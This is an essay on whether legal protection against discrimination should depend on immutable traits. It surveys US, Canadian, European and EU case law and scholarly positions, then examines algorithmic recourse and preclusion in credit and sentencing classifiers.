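In 2023, Tennessee banned doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel because their gender identity differs from their sex. The same drugs remained legal for other conditions, such as early puberty. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *Skrmetti*. The majority held that the law classified patients by age and medical use. It therefore did not decide whether transgender people are a suspect or quasi-suspect class.

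Three justices did address that question and answered no. Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote that transgender status is not immutable because nobody can identify it for certain at birth. The patients in the case began to feel dysphoria at different ages, and some transgender people later "detransition", meaning they identify with their sex again. Justice Samuel Alito similarly wrote that people move into and out of the class.

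This argument seems weaker than it looks, because a trait can change over a person's life without the person being able to change it. Evidence that some people detransition doesn't show that any of them could have done so at will. Age also changes by itself, yet Alito calls it immutable in the same opinion. He could reply that ageing is predictable and happens to everybody, while gender identity shifts for some people and not others, but predictability is different from immutability and has little to do with whether a person can fairly be expected to change. Alito's other factors give him a better argument. He also finds no history of discrimination comparable to that against racial minorities or women, and says that no single characteristic is enough.

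Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that transgender people are a quasi-suspect class, without claiming that their status is immutable. She relied on their lack of political power, the irrelevance of the trait to a person's ability to contribute to society, and a history of discrimination that includes bans on cross-dressing from 1843 onwards. She answered the objection that the group is too varied and hard to identify by saying that the same is true of many racial and ethnic groups.

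A year later, in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), the Court again left the question open. B.P.J., a transgender girl, had taken puberty blockers before male puberty and later took hormones. West Virginia barred her from girls' school sports. The Court held, six to three, that the ban did not violate equal protection. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the ban classified students by biological sex and would survive either rational basis review or intermediate scrutiny, so the Court did not have to decide which standard applies to transgender classifications. Thomas wrote separately that gender dysphoria is a "mutable mental state", while Sotomayor repeated that transgender status is quasi-suspect. Federal appeals courts remain divided on the question, according to the Congressional Research Service.

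B.P.J. had argued that her exclusion violated Title IX, the 1972 statute against sex discrimination in education. To show that "sex" in that statute means biological sex, Kavanaugh also quoted Brennan's description of sex in *Frontiero* as an immutable characteristic. Brennan had written it to explain why the government should rarely treat people differently because of sex, but the majority in 2026 relied on it in a ruling that allowed schools to separate athletes by sex.

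### Canada's test of unacceptable cost

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms has an open list of protected grounds. It forbids discrimination in general and names some grounds "in particular", including race, religion, sex and age. Courts can add analogous grounds. Only the legislature can add to a closed list, like the one in Title VII.

In *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999), members of the Batchewana Indian Band challenged a federal law that let only members living on the band's reserves vote in its elections, though most lived elsewhere. People can usually change where they live, so a court applying a strict immutability test would probably have rejected the claim. The Supreme Court of Canada instead asked whether a trait is immutable or "changeable only at unacceptable cost to personal identity". It called traits of the second kind constructively immutable and gave religion as an example.

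The members won. Many had never had a real choice about where to live, because reserves were short of land, housing and jobs, and earlier laws had stripped some women and their children of membership. Moving back could also mean giving up work or family ties. The judges distinguished this from an ordinary decision about where to live, and they did not make residence a protected ground for Canadians in general. Residence was thus constructively immutable for this group but not for others.

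The Canadian test still excludes people. Nell Toussaint, who had stayed in Canada for years without legal status, challenged her exclusion from a federal health programme that covered some other migrants. In 2011, the Federal Court of Appeal held that immigration status was not an analogous ground, because people can change it without giving up their identity. But changing it may demand a great deal of them in other ways, and a test that considers only the loss of identity can miss someone too poor or too ill to regularise her status.

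### Two Latvian pension cases

The European Convention on Human Rights also has an open list. Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on grounds "such as" sex, race and religion, and ends with "other status". The European Court of Human Rights has read these last words broadly, so most disputes are about how good a reason the state needs.

Natālija Andrejeva moved to Latvia as a child, when it was part of the Soviet Union, and spent her working life there, although for 17 years her formal employers were in Kyiv and Moscow. After the Soviet Union broke up, she became a "permanently resident non-citizen", a status that Latvia gave to many former Soviet citizens. The government left those 17 years out of her pension but would have counted them for a Latvian citizen.

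In *Andrejeva v. Latvia* (2009), the government argued that Andrejeva could have become a citizen. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument almost unanimously. It held that judges must take a claimant's situation as it stands, because a ban on discrimination would mean little if the state could answer every claim by telling the victim to change. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Nyquist v. Mauclet* (1977), about a New York law that gave student aid only to citizens and to foreigners who had applied for citizenship or said they would. Justia's *The New Equal Protection* notes that any foreigner could escape the rule by a voluntary act, but the justices still struck it down by five votes to four.

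In *Savickis and Others v. Latvia* (2022), the European Court came to a different conclusion. Five non-citizens complained that Latvia did not count the years they had worked in other parts of the Soviet Union toward their pensions, although it counted such years for citizens. The judges found no violation, by ten votes to seven. One reason was that the claimants could have applied for citizenship, so their status was partly a matter of choice.

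The two cases also differ in that Andrejeva had worked inside Latvia, while the years at issue in *Savickis* were spent outside it. The judges in 2022 also gave weight to Latvia's position as a state rebuilding its pension system after decades of unlawful Soviet rule, with no duty to pay for work done for another country's economy. These differences might have been enough to justify the result. The appeal to choice is harder to reconcile with *Andrejeva*, because naturalisation had been available in principle in that case too.

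In *Bah v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a refusal to give a homeless mother priority for housing because of her son's immigration status. The Court reasoned that immigration status, unlike sex or race, involves an element of choice, so the government needed a less weighty justification. Changeability lowered the standard the state had to meet but did not remove protection altogether. This is closer to the modest moral claim that immutability adds weight than to the claim that protection requires it.

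### Obesity and the EU's closed list

Karsten Kaltoft looked after children for the Danish municipality of Billund for about 15 years and weighed at least 160 kilograms throughout. The municipality dismissed him in 2010, saying there were fewer children to look after, but Kaltoft believed the reason was his weight. A Danish court asked the European Court of Justice whether EU law forbids employers to discriminate because of obesity.

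In Kaltoft (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not directly prohibit employment discrimination based on obesity. The EU's employment directive covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and the Court would not extend that list by analogy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open list of grounds, but it did not apply to Kaltoft's dismissal. Whether people can control their weight therefore did not affect whether obesity should be a separate ground.

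Kaltoft could still succeed if his obesity amounted to a disability, meaning a long-term limitation that hindered him from taking a full part in working life. The Court added that it would not matter how far he had contributed to it. This rejects the backward-looking version of the immutability argument, since the reckless driver who injured himself would have the same protection as someone born with the disability. But to win, Kaltoft had to show that his weight had seriously limited him in a job he had held for 15 years. The Danish court later found that it had not.

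### Why the results cannot settle the moral question

None of these legal systems makes immutability necessary for protection, since all of them cover religion. They disagree about what to do when a person could have avoided a disadvantage, partly because some have open lists of protected grounds and others have closed ones. Where the list is open, judges need some way to decide which new claims to accept. Immutability is attractive because it sounds like a matter of fact, but the Canadian test also requires a judgment about how much a person can acceptably be asked to give up to change a trait. Where the list is closed, judges have less room to ask whether a new trait deserves protection, so the arguments are about what the listed grounds cover, as they were with Jones's hair and Kaltoft's weight.

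The decisions may offer limited evidence about morality. Judges hear both sides of real disputes and have to give reasons, and courts on two continents separately refused to tell claimants that they should have changed their nationality. But the European judges later gave choice more weight, and the American judges split five to four. Most of the rulings also depend on several factors at once, so they cannot show how much difference immutability made by itself.

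Courts often refuse protection for reasons unrelated to whether the treatment is wrong. The judges in Kaltoft's case, for example, were interpreting a directive. Alito writes that denying a group special scrutiny does not deny that it has suffered harmful discrimination, and he notes that Congress has passed statutes to protect older and disabled people, who do not receive that scrutiny. In 1963, before Congress passed Title VII, employers in much of the United States could lawfully refuse to hire anyone Black. Race was as unchangeable then as when the statute took effect two years later, and refusing to hire people because of it was already wrong.

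## Should people lose protection because they could change?

Courts give little guidance to legislators considering whether to protect a new trait, because they disagree about what to do when a person could have escaped a disadvantage by changing. Scholars have defended three answers. Strict immutability holds people to their choices and protects only traits they did not choose or cannot change. Extended immutability also protects traits that nobody should have to give up. The third answer replaces the question of whether people can change with some other test. All three protect race and sex, but they differ over traits such as weight, pregnancy and criminal records.

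### Holding people to their choices

Clarke describes a 1984 case in which William Tudyman, a bodybuilder, sued United Airlines for refusing to hire him as a flight attendant. He had little fat, but his muscle put him 15 pounds over the airline's limit for a man of his height. The airline's medical staff could grant exceptions but did not give him one, because his condition was "voluntary and self-imposed". The federal court sided with the airline. In its view, Tudyman was suing for "his right to be both a body builder and a flight attendant", which disability law did not give him.

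One can defend this result without approving of the weight limit. Tudyman could have chosen either the job or his physique. If the law had guaranteed him both, the airline would have had to fit its rules around his hobby, and other employers would have had to accommodate other hobbies. Hoffman (2011), in *The Importance of Immutability in Employment Discrimination Law*, argues for wider protection but accepts that legislators have to weigh the protection of workers against the freedom American law normally gives employers to choose their staff.

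A related worry is that protection for identity has no clear limit. In 2014, a federal judge in Alabama heard the claim of a woman who sold hospice services and believed she had lost her job because her employer regarded her as obese. The judge compared her weight to a neon green mohawk, which might also hurt her sales but would not be an impairment. He was interpreting disability law, but a law that protected any expression of a person's identity would have to cover the mohawk.

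Some courts give a trait less protection because it will soon pass, as Clarke shows with pregnancy. A defender of strict immutability can argue, as with youth, that people will soon leave the disadvantaged group without anyone's help.

The legal scholar Richard Thompson Ford, whom Clarke cites as a defender of the strict test, raises a different objection, which concerns rights to cultural traits. In 1981, a Black employee of American Airlines lost a challenge to the airline's ban on cornrows. She had argued that the style reflected the "cultural, historical essence of the Black women in American society". In *Racial Culture* (2005), Ford argues that a right of this kind would make judges decide which practices belong to which group. A Black woman who disliked cornrows might then learn that a court considered them part of her essence, and other people might expect her to fit that description.

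Ford has a good argument against letting judges define a group's culture, but it has little to do with whether people can change. Judges would face the same problem with a cultural trait that nobody could change. A law that protected everyone's hairstyles would avoid the problem, though it would also cover styles such as the mohawk.

Standards are needed too, but that is a reason to ask what each one is for. An airline might well want fit cabin crew, and Tudyman was presumably fit. The legal scholar Janet Halley criticised immutability arguments in *Sexual Orientation and the Politics of Biology* (1994). She argued that if a government may disadvantage people for an irrelevant trait just because they could change it, it may demand conformity in everything that people can change.

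Strict immutability alone does not narrow the list of protected traits enough either. Hoffman lists height, eye colour, blood type and left-handedness as unchangeable traits that federal employment law ignores, probably because few employers care about them. Defenders of the strict test need another condition, such as a history of mistreatment, to exclude these traits, and defenders of the other positions can add the same condition.

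Religion is also hard to reconcile with the strict test. A defender could call it a special case because the US Constitution protects it separately. But Hoffman points out that the Constitution also protects political association, yet federal law lets most private employers dismiss people for their politics.

### Protecting what nobody should have to give up

In 2008, Congress passed one statute against discrimination based on genetic information and another that widened the definition of disability. Federal employment law by then covered race, colour, national origin, sex, pregnancy, religion, age, disability, genetic information and citizenship status. Hoffman, writing after these changes, asked what the protected characteristics had in common. A history of discrimination does not explain them all, because Congress protected genetic information out of fear of future misuse, with little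 evidence of past misuse. Nor does irrelevance to the job, because a disability sometimes affects what a worker can do.

Her answer is that every trait on the list is immutable in at least one of two senses:

1. It is an accident of birth.
2. It is unchangeable, or so fundamental to a person's identity or conscience that she effectively cannot change it and should not have to.

The second sense covers religion. Hoffman cites the legal scholar Michael McConnell, who observed that a devout Jew would be surprised to hear that he had "selected" Saturday as his day of rest, since Jews have believed for some 3,000 years that God chose it. The second sense also covers a deaf person who turns down a cochlear implant because she values deaf culture and sign language.

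She gives two fairness-based reasons for protecting such traits. First, it is unjust for workers to suffer for traits they were born with or cannot change. She argues that employers who did not know which traits they themselves would have would want a ban on discrimination. Second, workers should be free to make major decisions about their lives. Without protection, people might change their religion or put off having children to please an employer.

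This second reason is the better answer to the first position, because employers can put most pressure on people who are able to change.

Hoffman's definition is less convincing as an explanation of existing law. She admits that it cannot explain why federal law left out sexual orientation, appearance, parental status, marital status and political affiliation, all of which she considers immutable in one of her senses. She hoped the idea would persuade Congress to add them. Gay workers instead gained protection through the Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). The Court reasoned that an employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men treats him worse than a woman who is attracted to men, which is sex discrimination, so it did not have to decide whether sexual orientation is immutable.

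Two of the included traits also fit her argument less well than she suggests. The law on citizenship status does not protect immigrants who fail to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which seems to hold people to their choices. She counts pregnancy as immutable because some people's beliefs rule out contraception or abortion, but the law also protects a woman who planned her pregnancy and would not have minded waiting a year.

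The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan combines a similar idea with a condition about groups. In *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015), he argues that a protected trait must be either effectively immutable or a valuable choice. People in at least one of the groups it defines must also be "significantly more likely to suffer abiding, pervasive, and substantial disadvantage" than people in another (quoted in Foran). Race qualifies because Black people, for example, are at such a disadvantage compared with white people. Hairstyles in general probably do not qualify, since people with mohawks are not a lastingly disadvantaged group, but a hairstyle that employers penalise because of its link with a race might be protected under race.

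Foran objects that this condition does not fit laws that protect men and white people as well as women and Black people. If the laws were meant to close gaps between groups, letting employers favour the disadvantaged would be quicker. Khaitan replies that the law needs to be seen as even-handed. Foran finds this weak because it does not explain why favouring the disadvantaged would look bad. Hoffman offers a more practical reason, that courts would struggle to distinguish ethnic groups with a history of mistreatment from those without one. Group disadvantage can then explain why race is a protected trait, while convenience and fairness to individuals explain why anyone can sue.

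### Objections to extended immutability

Clarke has six objections to extended immutability, and the most important is that it conceals moral judgments. Judge William Norris, whose opinion in the case of the gay soldier Perry Watkins did much to spread the test, wrote that "no one could seriously argue that burglars form a suspect class". He evidently thought burglary was wrong and being gay was not, but his definition of immutability does not explain the difference. In the 2015 marriage case, the Supreme Court called sexual orientation "a normal expression of human sexuality" as well as immutable, and Clarke thinks the word "normal" is essential to the argument. Someone could agree that orientation is central to personality but still believe that gay relationships are harmful and want the law to discourage them.

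Halley had similarly argued in 1994 that we need a political theory, not a psychological one, to explain why a law against some conduct interferes with something central to a person.

Foran argues that a test based on "traits that people should not have to change" is circular. If the phrase simply means traits that discrimination law should protect, judges who use the test are assuming the answer. Appealing to identity doesn't solve this problem, because some people care more about their football team, their old university or their star sign than about their race or sex.

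A defender can avoid circular reasoning by giving a reason that does not mention discrimination law. For instance, people should not have to renounce a faith to get a job, because nobody can believe something on request and leaving a church can mean losing one's family. The Canadian judges considered reasons of this kind when they looked at how moving back to a reserve would burden band members. Foran's objection therefore defeats the formula only when it is offered without such a reason. Clarke's objection is harder to answer, because once someone has stated the reasons, it is hard to see what the word "immutable" adds.

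Her second objection is about people who are ashamed of a trait or indifferent to it. Many multiracial people, for example, do not think race is important to who they are. In 1989, when Congress was debating what became the Americans with Disabilities Act, Senator Jesse Helms complained that employers could no longer set moral standards by asking applicants whether they had HIV. Congress protected people with HIV anyway, after supporters of the bill appealed to compassion. Few people with the virus would have called it part of their identity. Halley likewise pointed out that treating sexual orientation as the core of a person leaves out bisexual people who do not experience it that way and people who treat sexuality as play.

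The objection is weaker than these examples suggest. Extended immutability adds to the strict test without replacing it, so it still covers race and HIV because people cannot get rid of them, whether or not they value them. It does miss traits that people might be able to change and would be glad to lose.

Clarke also fears that calling a trait fundamental will reinforce stereotypes. Before 2003, when states could still make gay sex a crime, some courts treated being gay as a sign that a person had broken the law and would do so again. Describing orientation as the foundation of a personality could encourage similar inferences. But a judge can decide that nobody should have to give up a religion without assuming that all its members behave alike. The risk is greater if claimants have to prove how deeply a trait has shaped them, because that gives them a reason to present themselves as typical.

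Her fourth objection is the lack of clear lines. She quotes the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld, who asked, "Where is our self-definition not at stake?" Defenders of strict immutability share this worry, and Khaitan's condition about disadvantaged groups largely answers it. Legislators can also list the traits they want to protect, as they did when they protected religion without protecting every other deep commitment.

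The fifth objection concerns remedies. Clarke expects identity-based rights to resemble privacy rights, which mostly protect people from interference. When Americans had a constitutional right to abortion, the government could not ban the procedure but did not have to pay for it. Employment law can go further and require employers to change a rule that unintentionally excludes a group, or to adapt a job to a worker. She notes that bills against sexual orientation discrimination often left out claims about unintended effects.

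That pattern may have more to do with cost than with theories of identity. Federal law requires employers to accommodate both religion, which people can change, and disability, which they often cannot. Hoffman finds that Congress is uneasy about both duties and suggests this is because employers are not responsible for either trait. She also cites research showing that accommodating a disability has an average direct cost of a few hundred dollars, so the expense may not justify that much unease.

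The last objection is that claims of identity invite counterclaims. If a gay worker's relationship is fundamental to his identity, a religious employer can say the same of her conviction that it is wrong. In 2013, the US Senate passed a bill against sexual orientation discrimination that gave religious employers a broad exemption, and several gay rights organisations later withdrew their support because of it. Clarke believes such exemptions would be harder to defend if people compared same-sex marriage with interracial marriage instead of with religious belief. She may be right about the politics, but some employers would have religious objections under any theory, and a test for which traits to protect cannot also settle every conflict between the people it protects.

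### Dropping the test

Clarke would focus on the employer's choices rather than the worker's. She considers requiring a job-related reason for every employment decision, but prefers to extend protection trait by trait, starting where a bias is both unnecessary for the work and systemic. A bias is systemic in this sense when many employers share it and its effects add up to lasting disadvantages or few opportunities for a group. Foran reaches a similar position by requiring that a trait be morally irrelevant and attract widespread contempt.

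This approach puts the moral judgment in the open, where people can argue about it. It also handles Tudyman's case well, since a court would ask why cabin crew must not be muscular and whether many employers turn bodybuilders away. The airline might be unable to justify its rule, but Tudyman probably could not show that many other employers would reject him.

Changeability would probably remain part of the discussion, though. Suppose a hospital requires nurses to keep their fingernails short, which slightly reduces the risk of infection. The rule seems reasonable largely because nurses can comply in two minutes. If complying took years or meant leaving a religion, the same small benefit would hardly justify the rule. Judges who ask whether a requirement is reasonable will therefore need to know how hard it is to meet. But they would measure that burden without first deciding which people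 deserve protection.

### Weight, pregnancy and criminal records

The table compares what the three positions imply when an employer turns someone away because of each trait.

| Trait | Holding people to their choices | Extended immutability | Dropping the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Protect only people who cannot help it | Protect if change is too hard; identity is a weak argument | Protect unless the job requires a certain weight |
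| Pregnancy | Do not protect, except as part of sex | Protect | Protect |
| Criminal record | Do not protect people with convictions | Depends on whether "unchangeable" is enough | Clarke opposes automatic exclusion; Foran would not make it a protected ground |

The first two positions' disagreement about weight is partly factual. Some courts have held that even severe obesity is not a disability unless the worker can prove a physiological cause. Clarke reads this requirement as strict immutability in effect, because it protects people only when their obesity has a biological cause. Hoffman considers obesity immutable and cites an estimate that more than 90% of people who lose weight by dieting eventually return to their original weight. If that is correct, even a defender of strict immutability should protect many heavy people. Newer drugs such as semaglutide weaken this argument because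 they help many people lose a lot of weight, so an employer could say that an applicant should have taken one. However, many people regain the weight after they stop taking the drug.

The physiological test can also produce perverse results. Spiegel, a karate instructor, alleged that his employer fired him for being fat after telling him that fat people were weak and lacked self-esteem. The court dismissed his disability claim because he had not alleged that the employer thought a physiological disorder caused his weight. The employer thus benefited from blaming Spiegel for his weight.

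Defenders of extended immutability can also argue that people have a right to be any size, but this argument doesn't fit most heavy people well. In a 2014 Gallup poll that Clarke cites, 51% of Americans said they would like to lose weight, and many campaigners against weight discrimination insist that weight is irrelevant to who a person is. For people who want to lose weight and could do so with great effort, the case for protection has to rest on the difficulty of change or the unfairness of the employer's rule. Those who reject the immutability test rely on the unfairness, so they would protect these people even if a cheap, safe weight-loss drug became available.

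Clarke cites a national study in which people who reported weight discrimination were 2.5 times more likely to have become obese by the follow-up. The study does not prove that discrimination caused the difference, since people who were already gaining weight may have faced more of it, but it gives no support to those who defend weight discrimination as an incentive to lose weight.

The dispute over pregnancy is mainly about who should bear the costs. In 1976, the Supreme Court allowed General Electric to leave pregnancy out of its disability insurance, partly because pregnancy is often a "voluntarily undertaken and desired condition". The dissent pointed out that the plan covered sports injuries, attempted suicides, cosmetic surgery and injuries from fights. If the company had wanted to deny coverage for the results of workers' choices, it would have excluded these too. Congress overrode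 the decision in 1978 by defining sex discrimination to include pregnancy discrimination.

Judges continued to treat pregnancy as a passing trait. In 2002, a federal court in Pennsylvania wrote that pregnancy is "not immutable" because its effects end at some point after the birth. It rejected a woman's claim because she had not shown that pregnancy still affected her around the time she lost her job. Discounting passing traits goes wrong here because losing a job over a pregnancy that lasts months can hold back a woman's pay and career for years.

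Supporters and critics of extended immutability would both protect pregnant workers, but for different reasons. Hoffman appeals to conscience and to freedom in major decisions. Clarke worries that calling pregnancy essential to identity repeats the old idea that motherhood defines women. She also doubts that anyone can explain why pregnancy matters more than people's other life plans. She would rather ask how the workplace treats people with similar limitations. For example, a pregnant warehouse worker who cannot lift heavy boxes and a colleague who has hurt his back need the same change of duties. Several appeals courts let employers limit such help to workers injured on the job, and Clarke suspects that the judges regarded pregnancy as a private choice. Congress has since moved towards her view. Under the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since 2023, most employers must make reasonable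 adjustments for pregnancy whether or not they do so for anyone else.

Supporters of each position can disagree among themselves about criminal records. Strict immutability protects a convicted thief if it requires only that he cannot undo the conviction, but not if it also requires him to be blameless. People who want to hold others responsible for their choices will favour the second reading. Their reason does not apply to someone who was arrested by mistake. Hoffman argues that arrest records are immutable and usually irrelevant to the job.

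Although she discusses only arrests, her definition also covers convictions if a trait only has to be unchangeable. An appeal to identity would not help people with convictions and might hurt them. Clarke observes that an employer who hears that crime is central to an applicant's personality will feel justified in rejecting the applicant.

Dropping immutability does not settle whether criminal records should be protected either. Foran would not make criminality a protected ground, because it is often morally relevant, while Clarke objects to automatically excluding people with records from work. In 2012, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advised that a blanket ban on applicants with records could be unlawful racial discrimination unless the employer could show a business need. Foran and Clarke disagree less than it first appears, because a record can be relevant to one job and not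 to another. Knowing that applicants cannot change their records does not help decide whether a record is relevant. A bank has an obvious reason to reject a convicted embezzler as an accountant, but a landscaping firm would struggle to justify rejecting someone over a 20-year-old shoplifting conviction.

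## How do classifiers treat features that people can and cannot change?

Recourse is a set of changes a person could make that would turn a classifier's refusal into an approval. To find out whether rejected applicants have recourse, a developer has to sort traits by whether people can change them, much as courts and legislators do, but the sorting must cover every feature and be exact enough for a computer. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) expressed the idea mathematically in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* and tested it on credit scoring.

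Recourse concerns only future decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes it from contesting a decision, which means trying to change a past one. Recourse also doesn't depend on how people came to have their features, so it matters whether someone can lose a trait but not whether she is to blame for it. The philosophers the paper discusses value recourse for reasons similar to Scanlon's for valuing choice. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano see it as a basic good for people who plan and act over time, while Sullivan and Verreault-Julien value the options it gives people.

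### Sorting the features

Ustun and colleagues sort features by how a person can change them. Savings can go up or down. Having a doctorate can change in only one direction, since a person can earn one but can't go back to not having it. Age is immutable. Methods from 2026, such as the one in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, still start from this kind of sorting.

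Features also depend on one another. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who gains two years of account history but also becomes two years older. If the classifier penalises age, waiting may not help her. There are also simpler rules, such as that a person cannot hold half a credit card or be both single and married.

### The cheapest change that works

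Given these rules, the method of Ustun and colleagues searches for the least costly change that would reverse the decision:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of a person's features, *a* is a list of changes to them, and *x* + *a* is the changed profile. The classifier *f* gives +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. *A*(*x*) is the set of all *a* open to this person, none of which changes an immutable feature. The cost function measures how hard the changes are. If no *a* in *A*(*x*) produces an approval, the person has no recourse.

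Suppose that a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 6:

score = 0.5 × savings in thousands of dollars + 2 for a degree − 1 for living in a certain district

Olga lives outside the district and Ingrid lives inside it. Both have a degree and savings of $4,000.

| | Olga (outside) | Ingrid (inside) |
|---|---|---|
| Score now | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 |
| Points short | 2 | 3 |
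| Extra savings needed | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Total savings needed | $8,000 | $10,000 |

Both women have recourse as long as they can keep saving, but Ingrid has to save 50% more to get the same loan. In the earlier comparison of the loss *L* from a classification with the cost *C* of escaping it, *C* is the cost of the cheapest recourse, and someone without recourse bears the whole loss.

Dollars are a poor unit for comparing savings with schooling, so Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles:

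cost = the largest value of |*Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ) − *Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)| over all changeable features *j*

*Q*ⱼ is the share of the population at or below a given value of feature *j*. If savings of $4,000 put a person at the 40th percentile and $8,000 at the 60th, the cost function gives Olga's change a value of 0.20. By default, it treats a shift of 20 percentiles as equally hard for every feature, although an expert can adjust the weights.

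Ustun and colleagues compared the cost of recourse, meaning how hard it is for a person to change a model's decision, under two credit models. They trained one on a full set of borrowers and the other on the same data without anyone under 35, and set both to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the full model and 0.66 under the model trained without them. In a separate test on 1,000 German borrowers, the model wasn't given gender, but the cost could still differ between men and women with similar predicted risk, so removing an immutable trait from the inputs doesn't ensure that recourse is equally hard for everyone.

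Some recourse is also useless as advice. For a 28-year-old, Ustun and colleagues' method listed changes that included making one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. This may improve the score, but no sensible lender wants borrowers to pay late.

### When no change is enough

Now suppose neither woman can save more than $8,000 in total and Ingrid cannot move. Olga can reach a score of exactly 6, but Ingrid can reach only 5, so the lender will refuse her for as long as it uses this formula. This is preclusion, in which a classifier will refuse a person whatever she does.

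Ingrid cannot qualify with both the district penalty and a limit on her savings, but she could if either were removed. Ustun and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the lender's formula does. If features have no limits, one changeable feature is enough to give everyone recourse, but if they all have limits, a single immutable feature may leave some people without it. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) extends both results to models that make predictions from a set of examples supplied with each query.

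A developer who sets the limits too loosely will count a rise in income from $50,000 to $1 million as recourse, and one who sets them too tightly will wrongly conclude that some people have no recourse.

Most software for suggesting changes cannot establish preclusion, because failing to find a change does not prove that none exists. Kothari and colleagues instead try to list every profile a person could reach and run the classifier on each. The answer is "yes" if any profile is approved and "no" if the list is complete and every profile is refused. If the list is incomplete and no profile on it is approved, the test gives no answer. In whole thousands, Ingrid could have savings of 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, which would give her scores of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. None of these scores is enough for approval, and saving less would only lower her score, so the answer for her is "no".

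Even an accurate classifier can permanently deny loans to people who would have repaid. Kothari and colleagues construct an example with two features, having applied before and being at least 60, each of which can change only from "no" to "yes". In their data, 42 people have both features, and 27 of them failed to repay while 15 repaid. The most accurate classifier refuses all 42. None of them can become younger or undo an earlier application, so the 15 who would repay have no way to get a loan.

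The researchers then ran the test on three real credit datasets, using three common types of model. The table gives the percentage of refused people who had no recourse.

| Data | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity credit | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

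Within each row, the people and the limits on what they could change were the same for every model, so the number of people a classifier shuts out depends on the model as well as on immutable features. In the largest data set, one type of model shut out 16.5% of people and another shut out almost none. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers counted only limits that apply to everybody, such as being unable to get younger.

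Links between features affected how many people had recourse. On the home equity data, about 99% of people seemed to have recourse when a standard tool enforced only whole-number and one-direction rules. With the full set of rules, the figure fell to 77.8% for the same type of model. Checking only whether each feature was immutable, as a strict immutability test does with traits, would have missed most of the people without recourse. Another popular tool, DiCE, recommended impossible changes to 42.1% of the people whom the XGBoost model rejected.

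### Newer tests for preclusion

Listing every profile is impractical when features such as income can take almost any value, so *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) tests a random sample of permitted changes. If at least 1% of the possible changes would work, there is less than a 5% chance that 299 randomly chosen ones would all fail. Seeing all 299 fail is therefore good evidence that almost no change works, though a person with a single unusual route to approval could still appear to have none.

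Cheon and colleagues applied this test to models that predict rearrest, using records of 29,400 people in New York State. They found that 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend would have received the same prediction even if their criminal history had been cleared. They then relaxed one rule at a time to find the cause. The predictions became much more responsive when they allowed age at release or a record of drug abuse to change, which suggests that these features were keeping people in the high-risk group.

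This test uses "changeable" in an unusual sense. Defendants cannot erase past arrests, but the researchers let the number fall to zero to see whether a clean record would have helped. They were in effect testing whether the model penalizes people for what they did or for what they are, which is closer to the older question of whether people are responsible for acquiring a trait.

Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, tested whole groups for recourse, meaning a way to gain approval, and included possible applicants who do not appear in the data. They divided the Give Me Some Credit data into 715 groups whose members shared the same immutable features. In 18.3% of these groups, no possible member had recourse. An auditor who checked only people in the training data would have wrongly cleared 12% of the groups, even though each included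 at least one possible applicant without recourse.

Lawless and colleagues also examined a risk score that Pennsylvania developed for use in sentencing. It adds up points for 37 features and labels anyone with fewer than 5 points low-risk. They found two groups, defined only by age and sex, whose members could not be labeled low-risk whatever their criminal history. Cheon and colleagues describe this as a prediction that every male defendant under 21 would reoffend. Outside experts had audited the score periodically without noticing the problem.

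Lawless and colleagues call such results an "insidious new kind of discrimination", because they come from combinations of features and depend on the particular classifier. Young men were already treated unfavourably, but that treatment has now become difficult to see. Preclusion alone doesn't show that a decision is wrong, since an airline may properly refuse every blind applicant for a pilot's job. Preclusion is more troubling in sentencing, where most people think a defendant's conduct should be able to change the outcome.

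### Removing the cause

Developers can sometimes restore recourse with little loss of accuracy. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on data about 30,000 credit card holders, varying only a setting that controls how many features a model uses. The setting had little effect on accuracy, but the models with fewer features left some people without recourse and raised the median difficulty of recourse for the rest, as scored in the study, from 0.20 to 0.39. The researchers traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. They suggested recording whether the person had defaulted *recently* instead, which can change over time.

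Lenders also have a reason to look for such fixes. Kothari and colleagues point out that lenders learn who repays only from the people they approve. If a model refuses everyone in a group, the lender never learns which of them would have repaid.

People can manipulate the features they can change. Cheon and colleagues showed this with models that detect automated accounts on Twitter, measuring accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The most accurate ordinary model scored 0.763, but 60% of its predictions were open to manipulation. Using only features that account holders could not change removed that risk but cut accuracy to 0.570. By testing many models for both accuracy and resistance to manipulation, the researchers found one that scored 0.727 and left 9.9% of predictions open to manipulation. Lenders face a milder version of this problem, since an applicant could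 borrow money from a relative for a week to inflate her savings.

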